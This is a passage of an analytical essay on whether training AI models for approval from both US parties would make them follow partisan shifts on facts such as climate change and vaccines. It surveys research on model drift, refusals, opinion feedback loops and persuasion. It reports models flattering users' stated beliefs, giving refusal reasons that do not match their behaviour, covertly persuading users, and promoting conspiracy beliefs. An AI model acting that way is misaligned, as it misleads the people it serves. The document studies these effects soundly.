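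The parties moved apart by 42 points, but their average barely moved. This resembles the row of the model in which both sides move apart, so the midpoint stays at 0 and approval falls. An AI model trained for approval from both parties might have kept the same position for 25 years while the evidence grew much stronger, which is worse than the drift that critics of cross-partisan targets often worry about.

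A compromise that called warming "partly human and partly natural" would also badly understate the human share. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, compared with the late nineteenth century. From 2016 to 2025, observed warming averaged 1.26 °C, of which humans caused about 1.24 °C.

Republicans' doubts about climate change don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the science. In Gallup (2008), the share of Republicans who attributed warming to human activity fell from 52 percent in 2003 to 42 percent in 2008, even as more of them agreed that most scientists think the planet is warming. Party leaders probably played a part. In Axios (2018), Tony Leiserowitz of Yale says Republican belief in climate change peaked in 2008, when the party's presidential candidate was John McCain, whom he calls a "climate champion",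 and dropped 14 percent by 2010. The three survey series differ on recent trends. Gallup's shows Republicans still moving away from the scientific view, Pew's shows them about where they were in 2016, and EPIC's shows a rise led by the young.

Childhood vaccination looks more like a case where only one side moves. In 2019, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans told Pew that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. In 2025 Democrats were still at 86 percent, but Republicans had fallen to 52. The midpoint between the parties dropped from 82.5 to 69 percent. School requirements are partly a question of values, since people can trust vaccines and still object to requiring them. But the parties have also split over the facts. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 31 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats said vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases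 they prevent.

The evidence on vaccines does not explain this shift. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded in 2011 that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had received the vaccine. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most since 1992.

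Most of the fall in Republican support came before federal policy changed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and in June dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In November the CDC changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. In December it stopped recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth, and in January 2026 it cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending a fuller schedule, and medical groups challenged the changes in court.

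Republican support for school requirements had already fallen to 57 percent by 2023, so the new policy can explain at most a small part of the drop up to 2025. The pandemic is a likelier cause. The policy still matters here because a developer who had replaced panels with official guidance would have had to change the model's answer on autism in November 2025, without a new study to justify it. A panel of ordinary voters might well have shifted less on this question than the official guidance did.

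### Drawing the sides issue by issue

Stray and colleagues avoid some of these problems by dividing people by their position on each issue rather than by party. Their data support this choice. The split between liberals and conservatives explained the most variation in people's positions across the 20 issues, but a second, independent pattern explained almost as much, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were more closely tied to that second pattern. A majority of participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

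But the party split hasn't disappeared. On every pair of issues, people who took the liberal side of one were at least slightly more likely to take the liberal side of the other. Each person answered only four of the 20 questions, so the picture of how all the issues fit together is rough.

With sides drawn this way, people who change party without changing their views have no effect on the score. In the six-voter example, the voter who quit the left party would have stayed on the same side of the issue. A reversal by a party's leaders would also have no effect unless its voters followed. If the issue had been civil rights in 1964, the supporters' side would have included most Republicans and most Democrats in the House, and that side's approval would have kept roughly the same meaning after the parties switched positions on it.

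Changes of opinion within a side can still move the midpoint, which shifts toward whichever side becomes less tolerant. People who switch sides can also move it, because they were probably lukewarm to begin with and their leaving makes their old side more extreme on average.

Someone also has to choose the question that divides the sides, and on trade that choice can change the result. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2025 that 83 percent of Americans considered signing free trade agreements an effective way to achieve foreign policy goals, but that the parties were far apart on tariffs. A researcher who asked about agreements might find little dispute, while one who asked about tariffs would find two large and hostile sides. The hostility doesn't simply reflect ignorance of the costs, since the German Marshall Fund's *Do Americans Like Trade?* cites a poll in which most Republicans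 expected tariffs to raise prices.

Defining sides by issue instead of party can make matters worse on questions of fact. In Gallup's latest poll, 33 percent of Americans attribute warming to natural changes. If they form one side, everyone on that side rejects the correct answer, whereas 28 percent of Republicans accept it. Using the PARETO averages for answers that people agree and disagree with, a correct answer would score about 0.56 among Republicans but 0.48 among people who blame nature. It would lose to a balanced answer in both groups, by a wider margin among those who blame nature. Stray and colleagues considered only questions of value, and this is a good reason to keep that limit.

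### Whether exaggeration pays

If the answer moves when one side moves, a faction might try to move it on purpose. Suppose the right prefers +1 but rates answers as if it preferred +3. With the left at −1, the midpoint becomes +1, which is what the right wanted. The left can do the same in the other direction. If neither side can credibly claim a position beyond −3 or +3, both end up at those limits and the midpoint returns to 0. Measured approval would then be 0.10, although both sides' honest approval is still 0.90, so the score would no longer be a useful measure.

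A small group can also move the midpoint a lot, because the squared penalty gives the most distant people the most influence. If a fifth of the right's voters moved from +1 to +3 and everyone else stayed where they were, the midpoint would move from 0 to one-third. Real surveys limit this influence because respondents can't choose an answer stronger than "strongly disagree."

A sincere move has a different effect from a pretended one. When the right really moves from +1 to +2, the answer moves from 0 to 0.5. This is closer to what its voters used to want, but they are less satisfied than before because the answer is now 1.5 away from their position instead of 1. The people who gain are those who wanted answers to shift in that direction all along, such as a leader trying to make a new position respectable.

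Actual raters score finished answers rather than stating a point on a line, and they can cheat by marking down every answer except the one that argues their own case. In the PARETO averages, the balanced answer won with 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. If conservatives had kept their score of 0.74 for the conservative answer and given every other answer 0.40, the conservative answer would have won, although liberals gave it only 0.48. If liberals had then done the same, keeping 0.75 for the liberal answer and giving the rest 0.40, the balanced answer would have had 0.40 from each side. It would have lost to both one-sided answers, and the choice between those two would have depended on a difference of 0.01.

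There is no sign that anyone did this in the survey, and it would have been difficult because participants saw only one answer per issue and didn't know what the others looked like. The danger is greater in a system where anyone can join and ratings have visible effects, because a campaign can tell its supporters which answers to rate low and check whether it worked.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that if people each name a point on a line and a voting rule picks the median, nobody can gain by exaggerating. Someone already to the right of the median doesn't move it by claiming to be further right. But this requires a voter in the middle, and a target that gives two opposing sides equal weight doesn't have one.

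## Whether retraining changes factual answers

If one party moves on a question of value and a retrained model moves with it, the model has not told anyone anything false. Following the party on a question of fact would be worse. In several polls, Republican opinion on climate change and vaccines has moved away from the evidence, but polls alone can't show that a model trained for approval from both parties would follow. For that to happen, four things must occur in order:

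1. Many people in at least one party change their minds about a fact.
2. They approve less of answers that state it, and a new round of ratings records this.
3. A reward model trained on the new ratings predicts lower approval for such answers.
4. The language model, trained to score well with the new reward model, stops stating the fact or surrounds it with doubt.

### From a changed opinion to a changed answer

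Approval of an answer can fall by less than belief in it, because people often approve of answers they disagree with. Suppose the share of Republicans who accept some fact falls as far as their support for school vaccine requirements did between 2019 and 2025, from 79 to 52 percent. Using the PARETO averages for one-sided answers (0.75 from people who agree, 0.48 from people who don't), Republican approval of an answer stating the fact would fall by only 0.07, from 0.69 to 0.62. The balanced answer, at 0.68, would then have the higher approval. These approval figures come from questions of value, and people may be more or less willing to approve of answers they disagree with when the question is factual.

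A reward model could easily miss a change of 0.07. Each answer in PARETO had only about nine raters on each side. Assuming individual ratings typically lie about 0.3 from the average, an average of nine will often be off by 0.1. The reward model would therefore have to learn the change from many answers to related questions. It might then learn something too broad, such as that Republicans now dislike confident statements about medicine, and predict lower approval for medical facts that nobody has begun to doubt.

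There is some experimental evidence on whether the language model would respond. Before training a model on human ratings (preference training), developers usually fine-tune it on example questions with good answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through both stages. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

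Most of the change in the model's answers came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak after 9 percent of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. The WildChat version probably became more neutral because the answers it was trained on came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides.

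Preference training usually changed the model's positions less. With the method that uses a separate reward model, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Another method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems to understate the two climate change results. They attribute the small changes to ordinary rating data, in which the preferred and rejected answers take much the same positions, so training on them does little to change the model's. When they built a data set in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions, though how much depended on the method.

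This result can support either side of the argument about drift. Two panels surveyed a few years apart would agree on most pairs of answers, so retraining on the newer ratings might change little. But training for approval from both parties would often involve comparing an answer that states a fact with one that gives each side a paragraph, and those differ clearly. A developer who also used the highest-scoring answers for fine-tuning would give the new ratings even more influence. The experiment can't show how retraining would affect factual answers, because Bhatia and colleagues removed purely factual questions from their test, and their ratings didn't come from opposing political sides.

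Models also learn to agree with users' stated beliefs. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes this to human raters, who tend to prefer agreeable answers, sometimes over more accurate ones. Ratings can therefore affect what a model presents as true. However, a model could learn to agree with the user without learning to take positions acceptable to a panel outside the conversation, or the reverse.

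### Other reasons an answer changes

If a chatbot answers the same factual question differently in January and June, retraining on new approval ratings is only one possible cause. The table lists others, most of which Metaxa and Engler also discuss.

| Cause | What happens | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The correct answer changes | Include questions on which the evidence has not changed |
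| New training text | The next model learns from more recent web pages | Retrain the same base model |
| System prompt | The developer edits the standing instructions given before each conversation | Keep the instructions fixed |
| Web search | The model finds different pages | Turn search off |
| Routing | The service sends the question to a different model under the same name | Run a fixed copy of the model |
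| Deliberate policy | The company decides to make answers less slanted or more cautious | Train both versions under the same rules |
| Earlier conversation | Previous messages or stored memories affect the answer | Start a new conversation with memory off |
| Chance | The model produces varied answers to identical questions | Ask many times |

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than earlier OpenAI models on OpenAI's own test, so a shift in answers between those versions could be deliberate policy. Earlier conversation is a less obvious possible cause. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes research in which a model's stated beliefs shifted as it accumulated context, although nobody had retrained it or tried to mislead it.

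Accuracy can also change on questions that have nothing to do with politics. Metaxa and Engler cite a 2024 analysis in which ChatGPT got worse over time at some mathematical problems and at writing code. Because accuracy can fall for nonpolitical reasons, a drop in accuracy on vaccines wouldn't by itself show that public opinion was responsible.

Chatbot answers vary so much by chance that comparing one answer from before retraining with one from after is not enough to show that retraining changed anything. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues that tested three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. When the researchers submitted the same prompt in new chats, the accuracy of the responses differed for up to 53 percent of prompts.

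### Shifts in political position

Several teams have nevertheless tracked models long enough to find changes that chance can't easily explain. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, by amounts that varied by topic and model. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time.

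The study measured political position and hedging, but not accuracy. The increase in hedging is still relevant because a model trained for approval from both parties would probably hedge about a disputed fact before denying it. But a developer might also add hedging to correct a model's overconfidence. Nogueira and colleagues based their questions on real regulatory changes, so some of the correct answers may have changed during the study.

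*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found a similar movement across successive versions of ChatGPT, with newer versions appearing less left-leaning. The researchers collected 4,000 questionnaire answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated versions of the models so that updates released under the same name couldn't affect the comparison.

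The earlier paper *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) compared the two models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose economic score runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 and GPT-4 scored −5.40, a difference the researchers considered negligible. *“Turning right”?* used more than 3,000 tests and found a statistically significant shift to the right, although every version stayed on the libertarian left.

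These studies also measured positions rather than facts, and the trend has exceptions. According to the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, GPT 5.6 is the farthest left of the models on one public tracker, while the much older GPT-4o is among the most moderate. A forum post is weaker evidence than a published study, but it gives some reason not to expect each new version to be further right than the last.

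Barmettler found no common direction in the Swiss questionnaire data. Of 12 pairs of models compared over time, six moved one way and six the other. At least ten would have had to move the same way for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a modest trend. The result is still evidence against a strong, general movement to the right. Because the questions were about Swiss policy positions, the result doesn't show whether models changed their factual answers or followed American parties on American issues.

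Even a steady rightward shift would have several possible causes. American parties could have moved the models through new ratings, companies could have set out to correct a left lean, or newer training text could have produced the shift. Aksoy and colleagues' dated versions don't separate these causes, because each new GPT model differs from the last in its training text, its size and its developers' aims.

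Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, including two releases of Grok. In each, a simulated user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda describes the newer version as more conservative, but adds that its average position across all users stayed about the same. A study that did not reveal users' politics to the model would therefore have missed the change.

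This experiment measured positions and refusals, but one of its topics, climate change, is largely factual. Although the American parties differ widely on climate change, five of the six systems held to their position whatever the user's politics, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. This is reassuring about current training methods, but nobody has shown that any of these systems was trained on approval from both sides.

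### Sudden changes

Some of the clearest changes happened within a day. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost daily from late July to mid-November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat", for a total of more than 12,000 queries. Eight of the models had no internet access, so they couldn't search for campaign news.

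To compare so many answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the average answer to the same question. They found abrupt, lasting shifts on September 3, September 24 and October 2. OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another around October 2, which explains the third shift, but the other two have no known cause.

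Retraining is unlikely to explain the September 3 shift, which appeared on the same day in several Claude and GPT models made by rival companies. One of these was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers were using a fixed, dated version of it. A fault or change in the researchers' own software would fit this pattern better than two companies retraining at once, though the researchers don't report finding one.

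Their measure also doesn't show whether an answer is true. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered one question about the vote by stating that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, it typically wrote that nobody had confirmed Harris and Donald Trump as the nominees. Both parties had chosen their nominees by then, so the new answer was wrong, but the measure recorded only that the answer's meaning had shifted. The full data set is public and includes 32 benchmark questions with known answers, as well as factual questions about the election process. A researcher could score the answers to these questions for accuracy.

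Vasilyev's more recent study used the public chat websites. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. This produced 16,500 judgments, each with a confidence level and a short comment. The judgments were fairly stable. For four of the five configurations, scores given 25 days apart differed by about half a point on an 11-point scale, less than the typical difference between two companies' chatbots on the same day.

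Three changes in the services stood out, and users would have seen little or no sign of them:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. Its comments on those days were 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less disputed among experts, at 3.49 out of 5 instead of 3.78.
- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot on September 27. Confidence in judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores became milder.
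- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave more neutral answers. At its highest effort setting, 14 percent of its scores for presidential actions were zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before the release. Words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared about twice as often.

Vasilyev measured judgments, confidence and hedging, and notes that stable judgments aren't necessarily correct. But the Sonnet result comes close to a factual change, since how much experts disagree is itself a fact. Experts are unlikely to have converged for a few days, returned to their old disagreements for one day, and then converged again. Routing to a different model is a more likely cause. Someone who tested Sonnet once in August and once on one of those six days could have mistaken the difference for a lasting change.

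### Changes in refusals

A model can also withhold a fact without stating anything false. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, the monitoring system that Metaxa and Engler describe, and reported on it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). The system asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records when they refuse. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 showed no such rise, which suggests that the increase did not come from a rule change across all of OpenAI's models.

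These percentages come from only a few pages. The researchers selected about ten for each topic, so the rise on Israel probably involved around four. During the Texas debate, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent because it refused two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion also rose, to 30 percent. When Dai and colleagues repeated some of those requests 100 times, GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the system had not previously recorded a refusal for the second page. GPT-4.1 never refused a control page on skilled workers. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but they could only speculate about why.

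The models' stated reasons do little to explain their refusals. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 percent of its refusals, yet it repeated hundreds of longer pages. A model that refuses to copy an article about abortion may still answer a factual question about it correctly, so refusal rates are at best an indirect sign of lost information.

None of these tracking studies isolates the effect of retraining models for approval from both parties. The researchers observed only finished products, and developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which step of training or deployment caused a change. Openly released models are easier to track because anyone can keep an old version and run it again. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked trustworthiness scores across 12 versions of such models. But even with a perfect record of versions, someone would need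 to control the ratings used in training to determine what role approval played.

### Whether opponents keep each other honest

Stray and colleagues hope that objections to misleading arguments will make answers more accurate, and they expect people to object to weak arguments for their own side too. If an answer contains a misleading claim that helps the right, approval on the left should fall, and the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides should leave the claim out. They cite a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues, which found that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking more than they hinder it.

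The argument depends on people objecting more to falsehoods than to unwelcome truths. The table shows why, using invented approval scores and a reward equal to the lower of the two parties' scores.

| Answer | Right | Left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a misleading claim that helps the right | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Includes neither claim | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Includes a true claim that the right rejects | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

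The left's objections remove the misleading claim, as Stray and colleagues hope, but the right's objections also remove the true one. The answer then contains no falsehoods but leaves out something the user may need to know. The target would favour the true claim only if objections to it were weak, for example because people on the right had seen good evidence for it.

Raters may not make this distinction. Stray and colleagues themselves note that psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views perceive even-handed coverage as biased against them. A rater who marks down an answer may have spotted an error or may dislike hearing the other side. Objections also can't remove a falsehood that both sides believe, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which most Americans believed in early 2003.

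The fact-checking comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because fact-checkers try to judge whether a claim is accurate, and none of the seven statements that participants rated in PARETO was about accuracy. A developer who wanted raters to act as fact-checkers could ask them to identify false claims and supply sources, which would give the reward model more to learn from than general approval.

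Stray and colleagues also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. That may be true of many disputes, but it gives them less reason to hope that ratings will follow evidence. If Republicans and Democrats trust different scientific bodies, a new report from one of those bodies may change ratings from only one side.

Other research shows that accuracy can conflict with favorable human reactions. Metaxa and Engler describe a project covering 19 models and more than 700 political issues, in which post-training and prompting made models more persuasive but less accurate. They also cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. Neither project aimed for equal approval. Persuasion is a different goal because a persuasive answer needs to win over only its reader, while an answer with equal approval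 must also satisfy that reader's opponents.

Stray and colleagues have not tested the effect on accuracy, but their data would allow a cheap first test. The answers and ratings are public, so specialists could check the factual claims in each answer without seeing its scores. If the objections work as they expect, a false claim should lower approval from the side it hurts by more than a true but unwelcome claim does. The test would cover only facts that appear in answers about values, and it couldn't show what training would do.

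### An experiment that would test the claim

A better test would train copies of a single model and vary only the panel. Researchers would ask Republicans and Democrats to rate the same set of factual answers at two dates and train a reward model on each date's ratings. They would then train one copy of an openly available base model with each reward model, using the lower of the two parties' predicted approval as the reward.

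This version would take years if the researchers had to wait for opinion to move. They could get a quicker result by building two panels from ratings collected at one time, with a different mix of Republicans in each. In one panel, 79 percent of Republicans might accept a given fact, and in the other, 52 percent. The researchers could create this difference by giving some people's ratings more weight, without recruiting anyone new. Adding more Republicans to a panel wouldn't help, because the score uses the average within each party. The shortcut assumes that someone who accepts a fact will rate answers the same way whatever the rest of their party thinks, so the slower version would still be worth running.

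Two more copies would serve as controls. The researchers would train one on a fresh sample of people from the earlier panel's population, to see how much answers change when opinion stays the same. They would train the other on the later panel's plain average approval, to see whether requiring both parties' approval makes any difference. Each kind of training would need several runs, because even two runs on identical ratings can produce different models.

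The questions would stay fixed and cover four situations. The table gives the expected difference between the later and the earlier copy.

| What changed between the panels | If answers follow the parties | If objections keep answers accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion moved away from the evidence, which stayed the same | Later copy hedges more or makes more errors | No difference |
| New evidence appeared, and opinion moved against it | Later copy is less accurate | Later copy is at least as accurate |
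| New evidence appeared, and opinion moved with it | Later copy is more accurate | Later copy is more accurate |
| Neither evidence nor opinion changed | No difference | No difference |

The first two situations distinguish the two hypotheses. The third is still useful because a model that never changed its answers would do well in the first but badly in the third. A base model's training data can't include evidence published after its training, so the researchers would have to include the same short summary of that evidence in the question for every copy. The quicker version, with ratings from a single date, could test only the first and last situations.

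Specialists would sort each answer, without knowing which copy wrote it, into one of four groups: states the fact, treats a settled fact as open, declines to answer, or states something false. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss a shift from a clear statement to a balanced one, which is the most likely change given the approval figures. The researchers should also ask for the same fact in different ways. A copy might present a vaccine's safety as disputed in conversation but still pick the right option in a medical exam, which would suggest that training had changed its answers in conversation but not what it had learned.

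The number of raters needed is manageable. To detect a 0.07 fall in approval of a single answer, assuming the same spread of individual ratings as earlier, the researchers would need about 270 people from the party at each date. If they pooled 30 questions on which opinion had moved by a similar amount, they would need about nine people per party for each answer, roughly the number PARETO had on each side. Training a good reward model would take many more ratings, spread over more answers.

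Bhatia and colleagues used models with three to eight billion parameters, which would be small enough for a university to train repeatedly. If the copies gave different factual answers, critics would have direct evidence for the claim. If they didn't, a company could still get a different result with a larger model, more ratings and longer training. Companies that keep dated ratings and old base models could run the comparison on their own systems without waiting for opinion to change.

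## When models influence the opinion they are trained on

So far, public opinion has changed on its own and models have followed it. But people who ask a chatbot about politics may change their views because of its answers. If they do, the next panel's ratings will partly reflect the previous model's answers, and a developer who trains on those ratings will pass that influence on to the next model.

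Two lines are enough to describe this loop. Let *x* be average opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, *m* the position of the model's answers, and *e* the position that outside evidence supports. In each round people talk to the model, and then the developer surveys them and retrains it:

new *x* = *x* + *a*(*m* − *x*) + *w*(*e* − *x*)

new *m* = *m* + *r*(new *x* − *m*)

*a* is how far people move toward the model's answers, *w* is how far they move toward evidence they find elsewhere, and *r* is how far retraining moves the model toward the new opinion. Suppose opinion has reached 60, but the model learned from an older panel and still answers at 40. The table uses *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5. Any outside evidence points to 90, with *w* = 0.1.

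| Round | Opinion, no evidence | Model, no evidence | Opinion, with evidence | Model, with evidence | Opinion, evidence but no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 54.9 | 65.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 68.1 |

Without outside evidence, opinion and the model both settle at 53.3. The model's outdated answers have permanently pulled opinion a third of the way back toward 40, yet a survey at that point would show the model agreeing perfectly with the public. With evidence, both eventually reach 90, but more slowly than opinion would have without the model. Evidence has no effect only if *w* is zero, as when people hear about the evidence only through the model.

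When a model is trained for approval from both parties, the side that trusts it less can have more influence over what it says. Suppose the left starts at −1 and the right at +1, and the developer retrains the model to the midpoint every round. If both sides move a tenth of the way toward the model's answers each round, they come closer together and the midpoint stays at 0. If the right ignores the model and only the left moves, then after three rounds the left is at −0.71 and the midpoint is at 0.14. Given enough rounds, both would approach +1.

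### Slower change, or none

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies a similar pair of equations. In its model, everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user back toward them. Meanwhile, social conditions keep changing, and so do the values that suit them. In the letters used above, people end up (*a* + *r*)/(*rw*) steps behind those changing values. With the default settings (*a* and *r* both 0.1, *w* 0.05), that is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistants had no influence.

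The three researchers then let institutions respond to people's values, which produces what they call "double stagnation". People adapt slowly because of their assistants, and institutions slow down because they follow the people. If *k* is how strongly institutions respond, society changes at this fraction of the speed that outside forces alone would produce:

1 / (1 + (*k*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*r*))

With *k* at 0.05 and the other settings unchanged, the fraction is one-third. It would be one-half without the assistants' influence, so most of the slowdown in this example comes from people and institutions waiting for each other.

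The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone uses an assistant, that its influence never weakens, and that some set of values fits present conditions best. The last assumption is reasonable for customs that help people coordinate, but Americans who disagree about abortion also disagree about which values society should move toward. The assistants are also personal, whereas training for approval from both parties produces one model for everybody. Tomašev and colleagues come closer to that case in an extension where a developer gives all assistants the same values, and there they found a lasting pull toward a single standard.

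In their model, assistants that learn faster do less harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a single AI that everyone shares. Each person starts with one piece of information, then repeatedly averages the views of those around them with the AI's answer, while the AI trains on a weighted average of everyone's views. Because people listen mostly to their own group, the larger group's information counts for too much. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves the final consensus no matter how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Above a certain speed, practically no weights do, because the AI copies the distorted views and feeds them straight back to people.

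The two results are compatible. Conditions keep changing in the first model, so old answers go out of date. In the second, no new information arrives after the start, and older answers are less distorted. A developer choosing how often to retrain would therefore need to know whether opinion is moving because of new information or because people are repeating one another.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop can stop evidence from correcting beliefs at all. In their model, users keep making noisy measurements of some quantity and combine them with the AI's belief, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. The AI forms its belief from the users' beliefs, but users treat it as an independent source. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

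Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies this confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

where *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they are certain to settle on something false. With 100 users, setting both kinds of trust at 0.09 gives 0.81, which is safe, but 0.11 gives 1.21, which isn't. New measurements add confidence at a steady rate while double-counting makes it grow exponentially, so the evidence eventually counts for almost nothing. In the two-line rule, by contrast, it always keeps its weight of *w*.

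Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may trust a source less when it pools millions of opinions, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Lock-in also depends on whether the AI passes on its growing confidence. A model trained for approval from both parties would often hedge, which might keep the product below 1.

### Simulated and real users

The same researchers simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, which the agents believed came from an expert. On every topic, the agents converged near one end of the scale.

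This result is surprising because averaging alone would keep opinion somewhere in the middle. The agents' move to the extremes may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and defers more than how people would behave. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation didn't test whether evidence could change their opinions.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations spanning about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop existed, variety should fall over time, and faster after each switch to a model version trained on newer human data.

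Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version switches, though several other measures gave unclear or opposite results for one of the switches. When the researchers tracked the heaviest users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. It also concerns what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and a new version might have attracted different uses without changing anyone's opinion.

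### What conversations do to political views

The evidence that a model's answers can change people's opinions is much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to be persuasive. The strongest models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. But in a smaller American experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

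Models can also persuade people of false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower their belief in it. Later corrections reversed the increase. In the two-line rule, *w* was still above zero after a model had misled people.

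A model trained for approval from both parties would not normally try to persuade anyone, so experiments in which models were not told to persuade are more relevant. In one of these, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models acting as a discussion partner. The control group discussed travel, and the rest discussed policy. Of those who discussed American political issues, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views.

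Encouragingly, these changes tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, question experts and talk to people who disagree with them. But the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same (a statistically insignificant rise of 0.03). If chatbots were drawing both sides toward a midpoint, the gap should have shrunk. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, though they didn't test this.

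All of these people were in a study that had them talk with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

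| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |

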